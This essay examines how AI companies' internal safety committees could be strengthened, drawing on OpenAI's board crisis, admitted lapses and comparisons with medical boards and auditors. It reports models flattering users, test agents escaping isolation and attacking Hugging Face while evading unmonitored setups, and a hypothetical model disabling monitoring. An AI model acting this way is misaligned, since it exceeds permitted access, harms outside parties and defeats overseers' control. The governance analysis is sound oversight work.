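The court never had to decide which witnesses were right about safety, because the jury found in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Altman testified that he had not tried to deceive the board.

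### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In November 2023 four of the six directors on the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as OpenAI's chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Dismissal was the greatest power the board had over OpenAI's management. Within five days Altman was back in the job, and two of the four directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had agreed to leave the board.

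McCauley explained the decision in a video deposition that the jury saw in 2026. She said the directors were concerned about Altman's resistance to oversight, lies, and what senior staff were telling them. The board needed management to keep it informed, she said, but "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Altman agreed at the trial that there had been a "breakdown of trust", but blamed misunderstandings.

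The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not run the company without its staff and investors. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. Many employees stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at $86 billion.

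The board also weakened its own position by giving almost no examples of what Altman had done, so employees had little reason to take its side. It might have kept more support if it had published evidence, though perhaps not enough.

People also disagree about how far the dismissal was about safety. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. OpenAI's summary of the findings, *Review completed & Altman, Brockman to continue to lead OpenAI* (2024), says that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI never published the full review. McCauley's testimony makes safety look harder to separate from the other reasons for the dismissal, because directors who don't trust the chief executive's information can't judge whether a product is safe.

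The affair is strong evidence that directors may be unable to remove a popular chief executive. It is weaker evidence that they may be unable to delay a single release, because a delay threatens employees' jobs and shares much less. Kolter's committee later obtained delays and, as far as anyone knows, employees did not revolt.

The dismissal also changed who oversaw the company. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones who left. In late 2024 OpenAI dissolved her team, which had studied the risks of artificial general intelligence, and she left because she saw no other role where she could do that work.

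### Mistakes that companies have admitted

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. Some of the company's expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released the update because its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

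In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had made the wrong call when it overruled its own reviewers. Few such cases have been published. OpenAI then promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the metrics look good.

Anthropic has admitted to smaller lapses under its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), it reported that it had finished one set of tests three days late and had been unclear about how to record changes to other tests. It also thought some tests might have understated the model's abilities, because staff had not used standard methods for getting its best performance.

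Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. That is plausible for a three-day delay, but tests that understate a model's ability could matter much more, since Anthropic's policy is to use them to decide which safeguards a model needs. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the lapses, but it alone judged how serious they were.

A company can also avoid a violation by changing the rule first. In May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, Anthropic narrowed the security standard those protections had to meet, so that it no longer covered some attacks by sophisticated insiders. The change may have been sensible, since such attacks are very hard to stop. But it also meant that any weakness against them would not count as a violation.

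At other times the company and its critics disagree about what the rule says. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model with High cyber capability, without safeguards that the *Preparedness Framework* required. OpenAI told Fortune that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods. No one outside the company rules on such a dispute unless a regulator takes it up.

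### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the most serious known failure of oversight at an AI company. It happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. About 700 AI agents took part, and they also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems. Not For Private Gain assembled this sequence from OpenAI's disclosures and news reports:

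| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents that should have been isolated communicate with each other. An OpenAI team notices but does not understand the significance. |
| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to the cyber tests, but advise that stopping them "was not required". |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI then patches. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the cyber tests. |
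| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an attack. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible. |

Staff had seen parts of the problem for weeks, but the failure came in deciding how serious it was and who needed to know. The advice of 27 June resembles a professional body's decision to dismiss a complaint at screening.

According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full cyber abilities, and the models then got around the controls meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face without being told to.

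OpenAI has also explained why its monitoring did not catch them. It had concentrated on the models its staff were using and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the highest risks, and had not monitored every test in which a model could use tools. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning were not running on these tests. In hindsight that was a serious misjudgement, because trouble was easy to foresee in a test of hacking ability with weakened safeguards.

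OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system also raises the computing cost of the activity it monitors by roughly 20%. The company doesn't say that cost caused the earlier gaps, but any company racing competitors has a motive to spend less on checks that slow it down.

Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the attack. As a criticism of the advice in June, that may partly reflect hindsight. One OpenAI employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while", and staff who see many odd events that turn out to be harmless may stop treating them as alarming. The decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to defend. Agents had crashed a server three days earlier, and OpenAI restarted the tests after a repair that did not contain the agents.

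The company was also slow to notice the attack. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI took about a week to realise its models were responsible, and did so only after the victim, Hugging Face, had publicly disclosed the attack.

### Did the committee know?

It is not publicly known whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation, but not whether it took part in the June and July decisions.

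If executives did not tell the committee, it had no chance to act, and the fault lies in how information reaches it. If they did and the committee let the tests continue, its judgement was at fault. That would be a worse sign for oversight by directors, because outsiders with good information would still have failed to step in.

In either case, the committee's power to stop a release would not have helped much, because these models were still under test.

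METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety organisations, published an investigation of the agents' behaviour and reasoning on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. The California attorney general's investigation may help to answer the separate question of how OpenAI's staff and directors acted.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta lost control of tests in which their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Someone had mistakenly left the Anthropic and Meta models without proper isolation. Not For Private Gain attributes those cases to an outside contractor's setup errors and considers OpenAI's case the most serious. Anthropic published an account of three incidents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first disclosure. The timing suggests one company's public failure can lead others to check their own records, though Anthropic might have found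 and published the incidents anyway.

### Resignations and the federal inquiry

Two employees publicly criticised their companies when they resigned in autumn 2026. One was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged the company's current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026).

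By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. He called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). The company could cite GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had shelved days earlier, as an example of slowing down.

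Robinson's criticism deserves particular attention because whoever leads the writing of safety reports can compare the evidence with what the company publishes. But the complaint is about culture in general, so outsiders can't learn from it which review went wrong. Coxon's warning is even broader, and Hubinger's estimate suggests that people who stay at Anthropic may share much of the worry but disagree about what to do.

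A government inquiry could produce more specific evidence. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

Later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could be costly and could force it to change how it designs its models, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

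A subpoena is mainly useful here because it lets the commission demand internal records, such as a reviewer's written objection, that the companies have no duty to publish. Whether the public will see any of these records depends on whether the commission brings a case or publishes a report. A subpoena does not mean the commission has found that a company broke the law.

### Why nobody can calculate a rate

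The nearest equivalent to a sanction rate for an internal safety body is the share of its reviews that led it to delay or stop a model. OpenAI's committee has done this at least twice, but the total number of its reviews is secret. If it had reviewed ten releases by May 2026, two formal requests for a delay would be a rate of 20%, and if it had reviewed 50, the rate would be 4%.

The number of delays is uncertain too. Kolter said that requests for more data had held up other models. A count of formal delays omits these holdups, much as a count of sanctions omits private warnings. A reviewer may also get a model changed months before anyone sets a launch date, so the most effective reviewers could have the fewest recorded delays.

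OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises, so the more useful figure would be how often executives reject its advice. OpenAI doesn't publish how many times the group has recommended against a release or how many of those recommendations executives overruled. For Anthropic, the useful figure would be how often the Responsible Scaling Officer withheld approval.

The missing totals can't be estimated from the known cases, because those cases are not a typical sample. A lawsuit revealed the committee's two delays, a newspaper revealed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI did. Lapses that hurt nobody outside the company are much less likely to become public unless the company publishes them. Companies also have a reason to publicise delays that make them look responsible.

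Even the secretive Senate ethics committee publishes yearly totals. None of the leading AI companies does the same for its internal safety reviews.

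## Which lessons carry over to AI companies?

AI companies can learn most from the older bodies about how to get bad news to people who can act on it. The best-supported change is to give a safety committee its own investigators, whom managers cannot choose or dismiss. Publishing yearly counts of objections would take little effort but might not change any decision. An appeal to an outside body would be the hardest to copy, because few outsiders could judge a model in the days before a launch.

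### How far does the comparison hold?

A medical board judges a person, usually after something has gone wrong, and can compare the case with thousands of others. An AI company's internal safety body judges a product that the company wants to sell, before anyone knows whether it will do harm. The body may see only a few major releases a year, each worth a great deal of money.

Lessons about how severe a penalty should be therefore have little bearing on AI companies. But a doctor who judges a colleague and an engineer who reviews a model may both have to say something unwelcome to people whose goodwill they need, so lessons about that situation can carry over.

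Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued against expecting too much from the comparison with medicine. At least 84 groups had by then published ethical principles for AI, and many of the principles resembled those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt thought that principles work in medicine because of four things that AI development lacks:

- a shared aim, the patient's health, and a duty to put the patient's interests first
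- a long professional history, which has produced detailed norms of good conduct
- tested methods for turning principles into daily practice
- legal and professional accountability, including the possible loss of a licence

Software engineers generally don't need a licence, so an engineer expelled by a professional association can keep working. Mittelstadt cites a study that found a leading computing association's code of ethics had little effect on engineers' decisions.

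Mittelstadt considers the commercial similarities between medicine and AI companies superficial. Hospitals have budgets too, and private companies develop many new treatments, but he argues that strict regulation stops hospitals from sacrificing patients to profit.

Changes since 2019 have weakened his argument more. California and the EU now have binding rules for the most powerful models. OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety questions, which resembles a doctor's duty to the patient. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) asked who rules could bind when AI has no licensed profession. The new laws bind companies, though individual engineers still have no licence to lose.

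Doctors have everything on Mittelstadt's list, yet most of those with several paid malpractice claims have never faced discipline. Shared aims and a long tradition don't guarantee strict self-policing, so AI companies might not police themselves much better even with both.

His point about accountability holds up best. He proposed licensing the developers of high-risk systems, and also wanted AI ethics to focus on organisations instead of blaming individuals. A licence would make it possible to punish an engineer who hid a test result, but it would do less about a risky release that the chief executive had approved.

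### What is easier for AI companies, and what is harder?

AI companies can act before a model harms anyone, so they don't have to wait for a victim to complain. They can also record every test, whereas a medical board may have to choose between a doctor's memory and a patient's. A safety committee can reasonably act on much weaker evidence than a medical board, because delaying a safe model for a week mainly costs money, while suspending an innocent doctor is a serious injustice that could ruin a career.

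Many employees also care about the risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that current and former staff of leading AI companies signed an open letter in 2024 calling for a right to warn about advanced AI.

Companies can waste all these advantages, as OpenAI did when its staff let the tests behind the Hugging Face attack continue.

In some ways, safety reviewers inside an AI company have a harder task than a medical board. They work for the company whose product they judge, and may own shares in it. They have to predict what a model will do, with no court verdict to rely on. Executives can also argue that a delay achieves nothing if a rival is about to release a similar model.

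The small number of major releases makes it hard to learn from experience. Suppose each had a 10% chance of causing a disaster. A company would still get through ten releases without a disaster about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so ten safe releases are weak evidence that its reviews work.

### An investigator outside management

The strongest evidence for any of these changes comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher.

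The researchers then ran a two-year trial with 473 plants. For some of the plants, they chose the auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, and had another agency recheck a sample of the readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

The trial assigned plants to the new rules at random, so it is much better evidence of cause and effect than any study of medical boards. But it changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Smoke from a chimney is also easier to remeasure than a model's tendency to deceive.

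In an AI company, the equivalent would be a small unit that could read test logs, interview staff and rerun tests. The safety committee would appoint its head and set its budget. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposed a similar audit team that reports to the board and hears from whistleblowers. Schuett warned that senior managers often find informal ways to influence such teams, and that few people know both auditing and AI. He also thought an audit of GPT-4's risk assessment could have delayed its release by weeks or months.

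Such a unit could use employees, outsiders or both. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares these options. Employees know the company and can see secret material without taking it outside, but the public may not trust them. An outside firm looks more independent, but it needs access to sensitive information and may not understand how the company works. Gomez and colleagues prefer a head of audit inside the company who can bring in specialists. That seems right for a safety committee too, as long as the chief executive doesn't choose the head.

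*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors examine whole companies, including models in internal use and the way executives make safety decisions. It defines four levels of assurance, from the first, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the fourth, where they could rule out significant deception. The paper recommends the first level for all leading developers and says the most advanced should reach the second soon. It describes the top two as not yet feasible, so for now even a good outside audit would leave a company some room to mislead the auditors.

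The best objection to having any investigator is that people may become less candid. Engineers who expect a stranger to read their messages may stop putting doubts in writing. Giving the investigator direct access to test logs would reduce this problem, since the logs don't depend on anyone's willingness to talk.

### Staff for the committee

American banks provide a good test of whether just having a committee helps. After the 2008 financial crisis, a new law required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer.

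*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compares banks that already met the requirements with those that had to change. It also compares banks on either side of the size limits. It finds that neither risk committees nor risk officers made banks less risky.

An earlier study, Ellul and Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2010), measured how strong banks' risk managers were, not just whether banks had them. It scored 74 large banks on factors such as how well they paid their chief risk officer, whether the directors overseeing risk had banking experience, and how often those directors met. When a bank's score rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk, a measure of its losses on the stock market's worst days, was 0.62 standard deviations lower the next year. This is weaker evidence of cause and effect, because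 a bank that becomes more cautious may both take fewer risks and give its risk officer more power. The study's statistical methods reduce that problem but can't remove it.

The two studies are compatible, because a committee may achieve nothing if the company creates it only to satisfy a rule, but more if it has expertise, time and status. Law and Hansen's results on medical boards' staffing are consistent with this. OpenAI's safety committee, which has no publicly known staff of its own, would be an obvious place to start strengthening such committees.

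Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram, has an annual budget of $20 million, according to *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023). Meta pays into a trust several years in advance, which makes it harder to threaten the board's funding after an unwelcome decision.

But the necessary experts are scarce, and hiring them for the committee may take them away from safety research. Schuett and colleagues also warn that other teams may check risks less carefully if they expect the board to do it.

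Another danger is that a company completes the safety paperwork without fixing the risks. Gomez and colleagues recount that in 2017 Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident policies but left known security flaws unpatched, and hackers exploited them. The committee's staff would therefore need to test safeguards as well as read about them.

### Automatic escalation of incidents

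The California bar's results with overdraft notices from banks are decent support for automatic reporting. The approach should transfer well to AI companies because they own the systems that produce the evidence.

A company could write down a short list of events that always trigger an alert:

- a model gets unauthorised access to the internet
- agents communicate through a channel that nobody approved
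- a model disables its monitoring
- a test crashes a shared system

The alert would go to the committee's investigators and the team running the test at the same time. OpenAI already sends some alerts like this to its own teams, so adding the committee's staff would be a small change.

This might have mattered before the Hugging Face attack. According to Not For Private Gain, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. If someone had alerted the committee when the messages began on 12 May, it would have had eight weeks to ask questions before OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, though it might still have let the tests continue.

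If the list produced 1,000 alerts a year and only ten mattered, investigators would find nothing 99% of the time and might stop looking carefully. Insurers' notices to the California bar are a warning, since none led to discipline. A short list and a named person who must answer each alert would help.

Brundage and colleagues also want serious incidents to trigger an outside review. A review would help a company learn from an incident, but Gomez and colleagues estimate that even a rapid audit takes six to eight weeks. Only people already inside the company could stop a test in time.

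### Published counts

Each year a company could publish how many releases its reviewers examined, how many formal objections they made, how long any delays lasted and how often executives overruled the reviewers. It wouldn't have to reveal names or technical details.

There is little evidence that publishing how often executives overrule reviewers would make a company more careful. The Senate's ethics committee publishes yearly totals and still disciplines nobody, though the totals let outsiders see this. But executives might think harder about overruling a reviewer if they knew the decision would be counted.

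Readers would have to be careful with a high number of objections, because a company that publishes 30 could easily be safer than one that publishes none. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies. Companies whose staff used the reporting system more faced fewer major lawsuits and paid smaller settlements, according to Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower hotlines a clear return on investment*. This may simply be because well-run companies are better both at encouraging reports and at avoiding lawsuits.

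Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when its safety committee delayed releases or required safeguards, what resources the committee has, and how it learned of earlier incidents. These details would reveal more about OpenAI than a count of the committee's interventions, but a standard count would let readers compare companies.

The main risk is that managers would persuade reviewers to phrase objections as questions. Kolter's committee has already delayed models by requesting more data. A good count of objections would include any reviewer's request that moved a launch date, and an auditor could check the count against the company's records.

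### Cases that outlast a release or a resignation

When a member of Congress resigns, the ethics committee loses jurisdiction. A launch at an AI company can similarly end a safety review, because the reviewers move on to the next model and nobody returns to unresolved objections about the last one.

To prevent this, an objection could stay open until the safety committee closed it in writing. If executives overruled a reviewer, the committee would set a date to compare the reviewer's prediction with how the model behaved in use. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that an audit's conclusions lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

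A finding made after release is still useful if the company runs the model on its own computers, because the company can restrict or withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with its flattering version of ChatGPT. But a company can't take back a model it has published for anyone to download, so the committee has to act before release.

A resignation should not end a case. If a reviewer leaves, the committee can take over the objection and offer the reviewer an interview. If the accused manager leaves, the committee can still finish its report. Former employees might refuse to answer questions, but the company would still have their messages and test records.

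Congress provides good evidence that a case can stop when the person involved leaves, but no AI company has published evidence on whether keeping such cases open improves its decisions. Keeping them open would take staff time. Overruled objections also look wise after an accident, so the committee would need a record of what people knew at the time to judge them fairly.

A change of ownership could also end a committee's powers. OpenAI is reportedly planning to go public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain calls on it to confirm that the safety committee's contractual rights would remain in force afterward.

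### Conflict-of-interest rules

Thomas Girardi's gifts to California bar staff show what can happen without clear rules. Brundage and colleagues draw a similar warning from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, that auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients find it hard to be strict. This could apply to AI auditors, who would have very few large clients.

Proposed rules would have auditors disclose financial ties and work on standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. People would also have to wait before moving between an AI company and its auditor. These precautions are sensible, but the evidence for them comes mostly from scandals, and it is unclear how many bad decisions such rules prevent. The Gujarat trial better supports a related idea, paying auditors from a neutral fund.

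A company probably couldn't make all its safety staff give up their shares, but it could ask the committee and its investigators to do so. It could also exclude directors from decisions that affect their other businesses. OpenAI has recently appointed two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain. A customer may want a new model quickly, though that doesn't show that either director would favour a risky release.

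Members who object also need protection. Schuett and colleagues recommend that a company should be able to remove a board member only for a special reason and by a special majority, and never because of how the member decided a case.

Strict conflict-of-interest rules could exclude the people who know the most. A ban on former employees would have kept Paul Christiano off OpenAI's safety committee. Rules about current financial interests would exclude fewer experts and address the more serious conflict.

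### Appeal to an outside body

Companies can ignore outsiders who only advise. Axon, which makes Tasers for the police, announced plans in 2022 for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board, and nine of the 11 members resigned. A contract can make an outside board's decisions binding, as Meta's does. But Schuett and colleagues point out that a company can break the contract and accept the legal consequences.

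The evidence from older bodies is mixed, as the British medical regulator's appeal in Hadiza Bawa-Garba's case showed. An appeal would also take too long to finish before most AI launches, and few outside bodies have the expertise to hear one.

A more modest version looks feasible. If executives overruled a formal objection, the company would have to tell a regulator confidentially before the launch and explain the decision. The regulator could ask questions but wouldn't need a veto, and the executives would know that somebody outside the company had seen the objection.

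Without such a route, worried employees have to find their own. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020, mostly in America. Half first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. At least 57% suffered retaliation. The sample came from lists of notable whistleblowers, so it leaves out people whose employers quietly fixed the problem. It therefore can't show how often internal reporting fails.

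Beri and Baker propose a government office that would accept anonymous reports from AI whistleblowers, protect them and pay rewards. It would need plenty of staff to review the reports. America's securities regulator received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year and rewarded only 47 people.

It is also unclear who should receive such protection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that including contractors could strengthen accountability but would require more reporting channels. The case for including contractors is strong when they run safety tests, because they may see a failure before any employee does.

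The most serious concern is that reports could leak, since a report about a model's hacking ability could help hackers. Executives might also tell the safety committee less if they thought a regulator would hear about it. Reporting only the objections that were overruled would limit both problems, but it would give managers another reason to discourage people from objecting.

### A reviewer objects two days before launch

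Two days before a planned launch, a reviewer at an AI company might find that the model switched off a monitoring tool in three of 200 test runs, or 1.5%. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 0.3% to 4.3%. If customers give the model a million similar tasks a day, even the lowest rate would mean about 3,000 incidents daily.

The table follows the objection through two invented companies.

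| | Advisory committee | Stronger design |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | The reviewer tells the head of testing, who adds the finding to a report. | The reviewer files an objection, which puts the launch on hold. The committee's investigator gets the test logs. |
| Wednesday | The committee, whose members the chief executive appoints, recommends a short delay. | The investigator runs the test 2,000 more times and finds 30 cases, so the rate is probably between 1% and 2%. |
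| Thursday | The chief executive considers the risk small and launches the model. | The committee orders a five-day delay for repairs. The full board could overrule it, but the company would have to tell a regulator first. |
| A month later | The public can read the test results but not the committee's advice. The reviewer can drop the matter, resign or go outside the company. | The committee checks whether the repair works in practice. The objection and the delay appear in the yearly count. |

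OpenAI's safety committee could already order Thursday's delay, but it has no publicly known investigator to do Wednesday's work.

The chief executive in the first company need not be reckless. Suppose a five-day delay costs the company $50 million. If the fault is serious, it will cause $1 billion of damage, and the delay gives engineers a 50% chance of preventing that. For society as a whole, the delay is worthwhile if the chance of a serious fault is above 10%:

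0.5 × 10% × $1 billion = $50 million

But suppose the company would bear only a tenth of the damage. Even if the fault were certain to be serious, delaying the launch would save the company $50 million on average, which is what the delay would cost. The best argument for letting someone else decide is that a chief executive who considered only the company's finances would launch whether there was a 10% or a 90% chance that the fault was serious.

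A company's share may be larger than a tenth. Schuett notes that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. Executives who remember such losses have more reason to wait.

By the same calculation, if the chance of a serious fault were 2%, the company would spend $50 million on a delay to prevent $10 million of expected damage. The first hold should therefore be short, and the investigator should be able to lift it within hours if the objection is weak.

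The stronger design could also make people less willing to object. A reviewer may find it much harder to stop a launch that colleagues have worked on for months than to describe a concern in a report. Reviewers would find it easier to object formally if they could first get a private second opinion from the investigator.

Responding quickly depends on having people ready. Meta's Oversight Board normally has to give its members two days' notice even for a remote meeting, and this model would be on sale by then. Neither company could have acted on Tuesday's finding if nobody had run the test, so the investigator should also help choose the tests, well before there is a launch date to defend.
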